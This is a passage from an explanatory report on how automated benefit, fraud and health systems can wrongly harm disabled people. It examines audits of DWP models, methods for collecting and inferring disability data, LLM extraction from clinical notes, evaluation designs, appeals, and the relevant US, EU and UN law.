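A fraud flag hurts an honest claimant only if the check that follows ends in a wrong decision or a harmful delay. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 honest disabled claimants and 50 of 1,000 honest non-disabled claimants. An audit of the flags would find no disparity. But the check requires claimants to upload bank statements within two weeks, and ten of the flagged disabled claimants cannot do this, compared with two of the others. Disabled claimants therefore lose their payments five times as often, entirely because of the check.

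The reverse can happen too. A model could flag disabled people twice as often without costing any of them a penny, if the check were quick and accurate. Repeated suspicion would still be a harm to them, but a different one. Few audits follow people as far as the lost payment:

| System | What someone has measured | What would reveal wrongful losses |
|---|---|---|
| SSA fast-track programmes | Number of approvals | Delays for people with severe conditions whom the software missed |
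| Medicaid frailty search | State plans, before the start date | Interviews with people who lose coverage |
| DWP advances model | Referrals and refusals by age, nationality, couple status and reported illness | Independent review of refused requests |
| Cnaf score | Checks carried out and fraud detected | Payments stopped in error, by type of benefit |
| Allegheny tool | Investigations by race | Investigations and removals by parents' disability |

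DWP's audit comes closest, but its definition of a correct referral can hide the loss. If an employee declines an honest man's request for an advance because a brain injury prevented him from explaining himself on the phone, DWP counts the referral as correct. The more often employees make this mistake with disabled people, the more accurate the model appears for that group. The one-day delay figure also excludes him, because DWP calculated it only for approved requests.

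The same question will soon apply to much larger sums. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In October, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. DWP answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no figures by group.

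A review can harm the claimant whatever its result. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reported on a woman whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. There is no evidence that a model selected her, but her case shows why an audit should count how many reviews each person goes through, as well as how many end in a cut.

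Fraud models also look only for overpayments. Every year DWP estimates both overpayments and shortfalls from samples of claims. In 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP overpaid an estimated 2.3% of its spending on Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for the extra costs of disability. Recipients missed out on the equivalent of 3.3% of that spending, or £950 million, because of gaps in what they had told DWP. About a tenth of recipients were getting less than they were eligible for, as were about a fifth of those on an older benefit, Disability Living Allowance.

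The shortfall arose because people had not told DWP that their condition had worsened or that they needed more help. These losses from incomplete information exceed the overpayments on the same benefit. No model caused these losses, and they are not strictly wrongful denials, because people are not legally entitled to the higher amount until they report the change. A fraud model would not flag any of these people, since their files contain no sign of overpayment.

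## Tests of remedies: better data, disabled evaluators and appeals

Many people were getting too little Personal Independence Payment because they had not told DWP that their needs had grown. The most direct way to get such missing information is to ask for it, and several American health systems have tried this.

### Asking patients directly

In 2019 researchers trained agents at a Colorado call centre serving 53 primary care clinics to ask new patients about disability when they registered. Brown University's *Using Implementation Science to Advance Health Care Equity for Persons with Disabilities* reports that the share of new patients with a disability status on file rose from less than 10% to more than 50% over six weeks and 3,673 calls, and stayed there for another eight weeks. Almost half of new patients may still have had no status on file. Calls took 18 seconds longer on average,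 or about 18 hours of staff time in total, and no patient complained.

In April 2019, staff at Johns Hopkins's eye clinics began asking patients whether they had any accessibility requests for their visit. Before then, staff noted a request only if a patient brought it up. Varadaraj, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *Identifying Accessibility Requests for Patients With Disabilities* that the answer was missing for 25.3% of appointments in the first three months but only 0.2% in the last three months of the year. Patients made a request for 9.4% of the 250,932 appointments with a recorded answer, most often for help with mobility.

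A completed field doesn't prove that anyone asked the question, and requests don't measure disability. Only 24% of the nearly 40,000 appointments for people with impaired sight included a request of any kind. Varadaraj and colleagues suggest that some disabled patients need no adjustment, bring their own help or hesitate to ask. Patients who booked online never saw the question, and the researchers did not check whether the clinics met the requests.

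The University of Michigan's health system relied more on patients to volunteer the information. *Spotlighting Disability in a Major Electronic Health Record* (Halkides, James and colleagues, 2022) describes an optional online form on which patients choose a type of disability and the adjustments they need. Ruth could ask for an adjustable examination table and help getting onto it, and staff at any of the system's clinics could look this up. By September 2022, almost two years after the launch, 4,732 patients had an entry, and 939 of those entries reported no disability. The system had more than 240,000 active primary care patients. It did not promote the form for at least the first year. The contrast with Colorado suggests that it matters whether patients have to volunteer the information, although the two places differed in other ways too.

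A form like this also needs upkeep. Michigan's staff have to recode and test it whenever they change an option, and a badly handled change can lose data. The designers added a button that records when somebody last reviewed the answers. A care agency could use the same feature to see that nobody had checked Ruth's file since her sister moved away.

Recording a need does not ensure that anyone acts on it. For *Can disability accommodation needs stored in electronic health records help providers prepare* (2020), Mudrick, Breslin and colleagues held focus groups with 35 staff at a health centre that already asked four questions about adjustments, and found that staff often still did not know what a patient needed. In CU Anschutz's *Documentation of Disability Status and Accommodation Needs in the Electronic Health Record* (2024), organizations that collect this information said that staff should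 ask before the appointment, ask again regularly and use standard wording.

Patients seem willing to answer questions about disability. AHIMA's *Equitable Care for Patients with Disabilities Starts with Documentation in the EHR* describes a survey in which patients with and without disabilities overwhelmingly supported collecting disability status. Patients and carers interviewed for *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities* were also comfortable with disclosure, but some feared it would lead to worse care.

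A larger planned trial, *Implementation of Communication Disability Documentation and Accommodations in Primary Care*, would cover about 90,000 patients in ten clinics. Its main measure counts "decline to answer" as a success because the response shows that staff asked. This fairly tests whether staff ask, but a clinic could get a perfect score without learning about any patient's needs if every patient declined.

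*To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024) is a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organization. It recommends collecting disability data well beyond clinics, wherever an organization already collects data on age, race or gender. It also recommends that disabled people help develop better questions and that forms work with screen readers. In one survey it cites, 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment but only 12% identified as a person with a disability, so a form that asked only "Are you disabled?" would miss most of the people with impairments.

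Collecting more data about disabled people increases the damage if someone misuses the data. Aboulafia and colleagues therefore recommend that organizations collect only what a project needs, use it only for the agreed purpose and delete it on request. They would rather developers use incomplete disability data, and keep improving it, than use none. They argue for these measures but do not test them.

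The health systems asked about access to a clinic rather than life at home, so their forms would not have recorded the steps at Ruth's front door or the days when her sister helps. A benefits agency would need its own questions about barriers and support, and the Colorado result of 18 extra seconds is a poor guide to how long those would take.

### Inferring disability from existing records

New questions do nothing for the millions of records that hospitals already hold. Rotenberg and colleagues propose using machine learning on those, in three steps:

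1. Researchers link some health records to a source in which people reported their own disability, such as a census.
2. They train a model to recognize the diagnosis codes that distinguish people who reported a disability from people who did not.
3. They apply the model to other health records that contain no disability information and cannot be linked to any.

This approach improves on a hand-written list of diagnoses because the model is trained on disabled people's own answers. Pavon, Previll and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning functional impairment classification with electronic health record data*, tried a version of it with 6,484 patients who had answered questions about daily activities. Their model used hundreds of variables from the health record to classify people by level of impairment. They concluded that it had potential but needed further validation. An earlier attempt,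 which linked US insurance claims to self-reports, did poorly when researchers checked its results.

When a model is used somewhere with a smaller share of disabled people, its flags are less likely to be right, even if its error rates stay the same. In a hypothetical hospital, 300 of every 1,000 patients are disabled, and a model correctly flags 80% of them as disabled and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 240 disabled patients and 70 others, so 77% of its flags are right. In a second hospital, where only 100 of every 1,000 patients are disabled, the model flags 80 disabled patients and 90 others, so 47% of its flags are right.

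A researcher who only wants to know how many patients are disabled can correct for this. The model flagged 17% of patients in the second hospital, and the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 10%

The correction gives the right total but does not identify which 90 of the 170 flags are mistakes. It also assumes the error rates are the same in both hospitals, but Rotenberg and colleagues warn that coding varies between clinicians. The method is therefore much better suited to research on groups than to decisions about individual patients. It will also tend to miss people whose files contain too little information for it to use.

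### Extracting facts from clinical notes

Clinicians often use free-text notes to record information that has no field of its own. In *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026) point out that a hospital may formally assess a patient's function only occasionally, while the notes mention it more often. Software that reads the notes could recover recorded information that is hard to find.

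In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) used GPT models to determine from thousands of notes about people with developmental conditions whether each person could walk without aid and whether they used any words. The researchers compared the answers with separate assessments. In *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to find and classify statements about mobility in 600 notes. In *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of intellectual disability in summaries about people with severe mental illness.

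All three report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number. A perfect score is 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Study | What the software had to find | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Kaster and colleagues, 125 people with rare genetic conditions | Walks without aid | 0.95 |
| Same people | Uses any words | 0.92 |
| Kaster and colleagues, 260 people with cerebral palsy | Walks without aid | 0.90 |
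| Same people | Uses any words | 0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, results per patient | Any statement about mobility | 0.88 |
| Same patients | Whether mobility was impaired | 0.90 |
| Edwards and colleagues, 314 summaries | Intellectual disability | 0.87 |

The low score of 0.68 is partly due to differing definitions. The assessments of people with cerebral palsy measured how far their condition affected speech, or how well they communicated with others. Someone who talks through an electronic device might count as using words under one definition but not another, so the software could interpret a note correctly and still be marked wrong.

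These scores also come from people with fairly full files. Kaster and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than five suitable notes. This and their other rules reduced the cerebral palsy group from 633 people to 260. Of the notes Liu and colleagues collected, 48% did not mention mobility, so even perfect software could not extract information about it from them.

Another difficulty is that clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Many people with cerebral palsy had weekly physical therapy notes with an identical history section, which produced a run of "no" answers about walking. The researchers changed the rule to count a person as able to walk if any note produced a "yes". This may work for research, but if a care agency used the same rule, one note that overstated a person's ability could outweigh thirty others.

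Researchers must also judge how strictly to score the software. When a note mentioned lower-leg pain during activities, Llama 3 reported a limitation in changing or maintaining body position, although the note described no such limitation. Liu and colleagues counted this as an error in their main results. When they accepted such inferences as clinically reasonable, the patient-level scores rose to 0.96 and 0.95. The stricter scores are the better guide for a benefits agency, which needs to know whether a clinician observed a limitation or a language model inferred it.

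In a study of dementia by Laurentiev (2024), keyword searching, an older method, wrongly identified problems with basic daily activities in 4.5% of cases, compared with 0.2% for machine learning. *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF* used documents from real US disability benefit claims, so it is unusually relevant to benefits agencies. Many were scans that the software had converted badly into text, and an agency with old paper files would have the same problem.

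The software's price is unlikely to be an obstacle. Kaster and colleagues calculated that all their tests cost $460.73, and one pass with GPT-4o cost little more than a cent per note. Checking the answers would cost far more. Rotenberg and colleagues cite a team that tried to find patients with chronic mobility disabilities automatically but had to go back to reading charts by hand.

### Consent, privacy and the medical definition

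Rotenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a model would label people without their explicit consent, including those who conceal a disability or do not consider themselves disabled. They would therefore let only researchers who study inequality use the models and linked data. Insurers would have no access, and hospitals could not use the labels in routine clinical decisions without safeguards. Disabled people would help decide whether the method was acceptable.

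This is a reasonable answer while the restriction lasts, but a later management or government could relax it after the labels have been created. Deleting each person's label once researchers have calculated the group totals would reduce that risk. Refusing to infer disability at all also has a drawback, because a hospital that cannot identify its disabled patients cannot find out whether they die at a higher rate than other patients.

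The objection about definitions is harder to answer. Edwards and colleagues gave their models a definition of intellectual disability from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, along with signs such as premature birth and attendance at a special school. When they checked the results against genetic data, the people whom the best model classified as having an intellectual disability had about 29 times the odds of carrying certain rare variants linked to developmental disorders (margin of error 7 to 107). This is good evidence that the model found a medically distinct group, as intended. It doesn't show who needs help with cooking or paying bills, and a benefits office that used the label would also be adopting the medical model of disability.

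Training on self-reports only partly avoids this. The 2021 census in England, for example, asked people about long-lasting conditions or illnesses and whether these reduced their ability to carry out daily activities. It did not ask about stairs or missing ramps, so a model trained on the answers would not learn about them. Extracting separate facts, such as whether someone can walk or speak, at least avoids forcing each person into a single category.

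### Disabled people as designers and judges

When Kim and colleagues built DisaBench, disabled contributors could effectively veto any proposed category of harm that they did not recognize as meaningful, however easy it was to measure. Contributors also helped to identify harms that existing lists had not spelled out for disability, such as answers so long or inconsistently formatted that they overload some readers, and answers that feed an anxious or compulsive pattern. Half of the ordinary mental health prompts that tested for this second harm produced harmful answers, which a test without that category would have missed.

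Disabled people's participation clearly changed what the team measured. But no non-disabled team designed a test for comparison, so the study can't show how many of the harms such a team would have found. It also matters which disabled people take part. Kim and colleagues recruited workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, which leaves out people without jobs. Each of their raters gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience, although the raters agreed almost completely on the order of the categories.

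Disabled people sometimes prefer a machine's judgements to those of other disabled people. In the comparison of notes on ableist language, 43.9% of participants preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% preferred the human notes and 32.7% had no preference. Participants rated the human notes slightly higher for spotting ableist phrases in six of the seven surveys, and the AI notes higher for correcting them in six of the seven. However, Smith and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the human comments, which they then edited by hand, so the comparison did not fully separate human work from AI work. All the participants also had at least a bachelor's degree.

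Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), in *Disability data futures*, imagine a health record that patients, the people around them and clinicians write together. AI would organize their accounts without merging them into a single version. Ruth's therapist might write that Ruth gets into bed independently. Ruth might add that she can do it in the morning but not after work, and her sister might add that she lifts Ruth on bad days. A current summary would probably keep only the therapist's statement.

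The chapter's proposal would address the missing personal account more directly than any of the other remedies, but nobody has tested it. A caseworker with forty files would have more to read, and an agency would still have to decide how many hours to grant when the accounts disagreed.

### Prompts, further training and reweighting

Changing a model's instructions takes little effort but has had mixed results so far. Giving a model a list of assistive technologies improved some answers to disabled users but not others, and telling a model to reword stigmatizing notes only partly removed the notes' effect. Further training can worsen results, as alignment training did for disabled job candidates.

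Smith and colleagues first tried training GPT-4o on guides to avoiding ableist language, but its notes were often inconsistent and too critical. Two prompts in sequence worked better, although they give no scores for that comparison. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than bias. They studied Llama 3's mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. This raised the F1 score for finding statements about mobility at all three sites (from 0.66 to 0.73 at the first) but lowered the score for judging whether mobility was impaired at all three (from 0.89 to 0.83 at the first). A developer who fixes one fault with a new prompt therefore has to repeat the other tests.

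Developers can also change how much each training case counts, a method that Rotenberg and colleagues recommend for groups with few cases. In the earlier example of a rare condition, five people each needed 40 hours of help a week, the general average was 10, and the model predicted 16. Counting each of the five people 20 times raises the prediction to (100 × 40 + 20 × 10) ÷ 120 = 35 hours, much closer to what they need, without any new records.

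The developer must first know which five records to reweight, which is difficult if nobody recorded the condition. Reweighting also magnifies errors in those records. If staff shortages had limited those five people to 24 hours, and the records show the hours they received, reweighting would push the prediction towards 24. None of these tests measured whether fewer people wrongly lost care or money.

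### Explanations, reviewers and appeals

Adjusting a model's average won't supply a fact about one person, such as Ruth's eleven steps. Someone has to notice that the fact is missing and have a way to add it.

An explanation can help Ruth notice what is missing, depending on its content. Rotenberg and colleagues recommend checking what a model relies on with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the recorded facts according to how much each one changes it. If the average client gets eight hours and the model predicts two for Ruth, the explanation might attribute four hours of the difference to "no recent admissions" and two to "condition stable". The steps cannot appear in that explanation because they were never an input. A notice that said "we have no information about access to your home" would be more useful to her, and the agency could produce it from a list of blank fields.

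A person who is refused care then has to appeal. Very few of the people UnitedHealth refused did so, according to the lawsuit against it. Those least able to appeal, such as people who cannot use the form, may also have the least information on file. A successful appeal also needs evidence, and a person who has never had a home assessment has little to send.

An agency could look for mistakes itself instead of waiting for people to appeal. In a hypothetical programme, a formula cuts help for 3,000 people, and 1,000 of the cuts are wrong because a fact is missing. If 100 of those 1,000 people appeal and 80 win, appeals correct 8% of the mistakes. The agency could instead phone all 3,000 people before the cuts take effect, which would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes a call. If the calls uncovered the missing fact for 420 people, each correction would take about 2.4 hours of work. The real figures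 could be very different, but an agency could estimate them by phoning a random sample.

Reviewers sometimes overrule software, as physicians in Medicare's Texas pilot and child welfare workers in Allegheny County did. But the doctors Obermeyer and colleagues studied corrected little of the software's bias, and Australian staff will have to follow the budget method.

These systems make such different decisions that their results can't be ranked. The results are consistent with the idea that a reviewer needs both information that the software lacks and the authority to act on it. A caseworker who reads the same summary of Ruth's file, with the same word "stable", has no basis for disagreeing. An agency could test its reviewers by giving them invented files with a wrong recommendation and a missing fact. Letting half the reviewers phone the "applicant" would show how much the call adds.

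### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies a similar ban to health programmes. Both remain in force in December 2026. Halkides and colleagues cite them among the laws that require health care to be accessible, and observe that many clinics are still inaccessible.

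A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 specifically addresses software that supports decisions about patients. It gave health organizations until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A tool that predicts costs from bills might not use disability as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still cover it, but the duty to identify tools might not.

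The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Its requirements for such systems include suitable data and human oversight, and people affected by a decision gain a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it. Under strict conditions, developers may also process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which could help with audits that lack data on who is disabled. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for benefits systems, so claimants cannot assume that they already apply. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a flowchart like the one in Arkansas might fall outside it.

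The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities describes disability as arising when impairments interact with barriers. Countries that ratify it must collect the data they need to put it into effect, protect people's privacy when doing so, and involve disabled people in decisions that concern them. Britain and Australia have ratified it. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it. British and Australian claimants generally cannot enforce the convention directly in their own courts. They can complain to a UN committee, but its findings are not binding.
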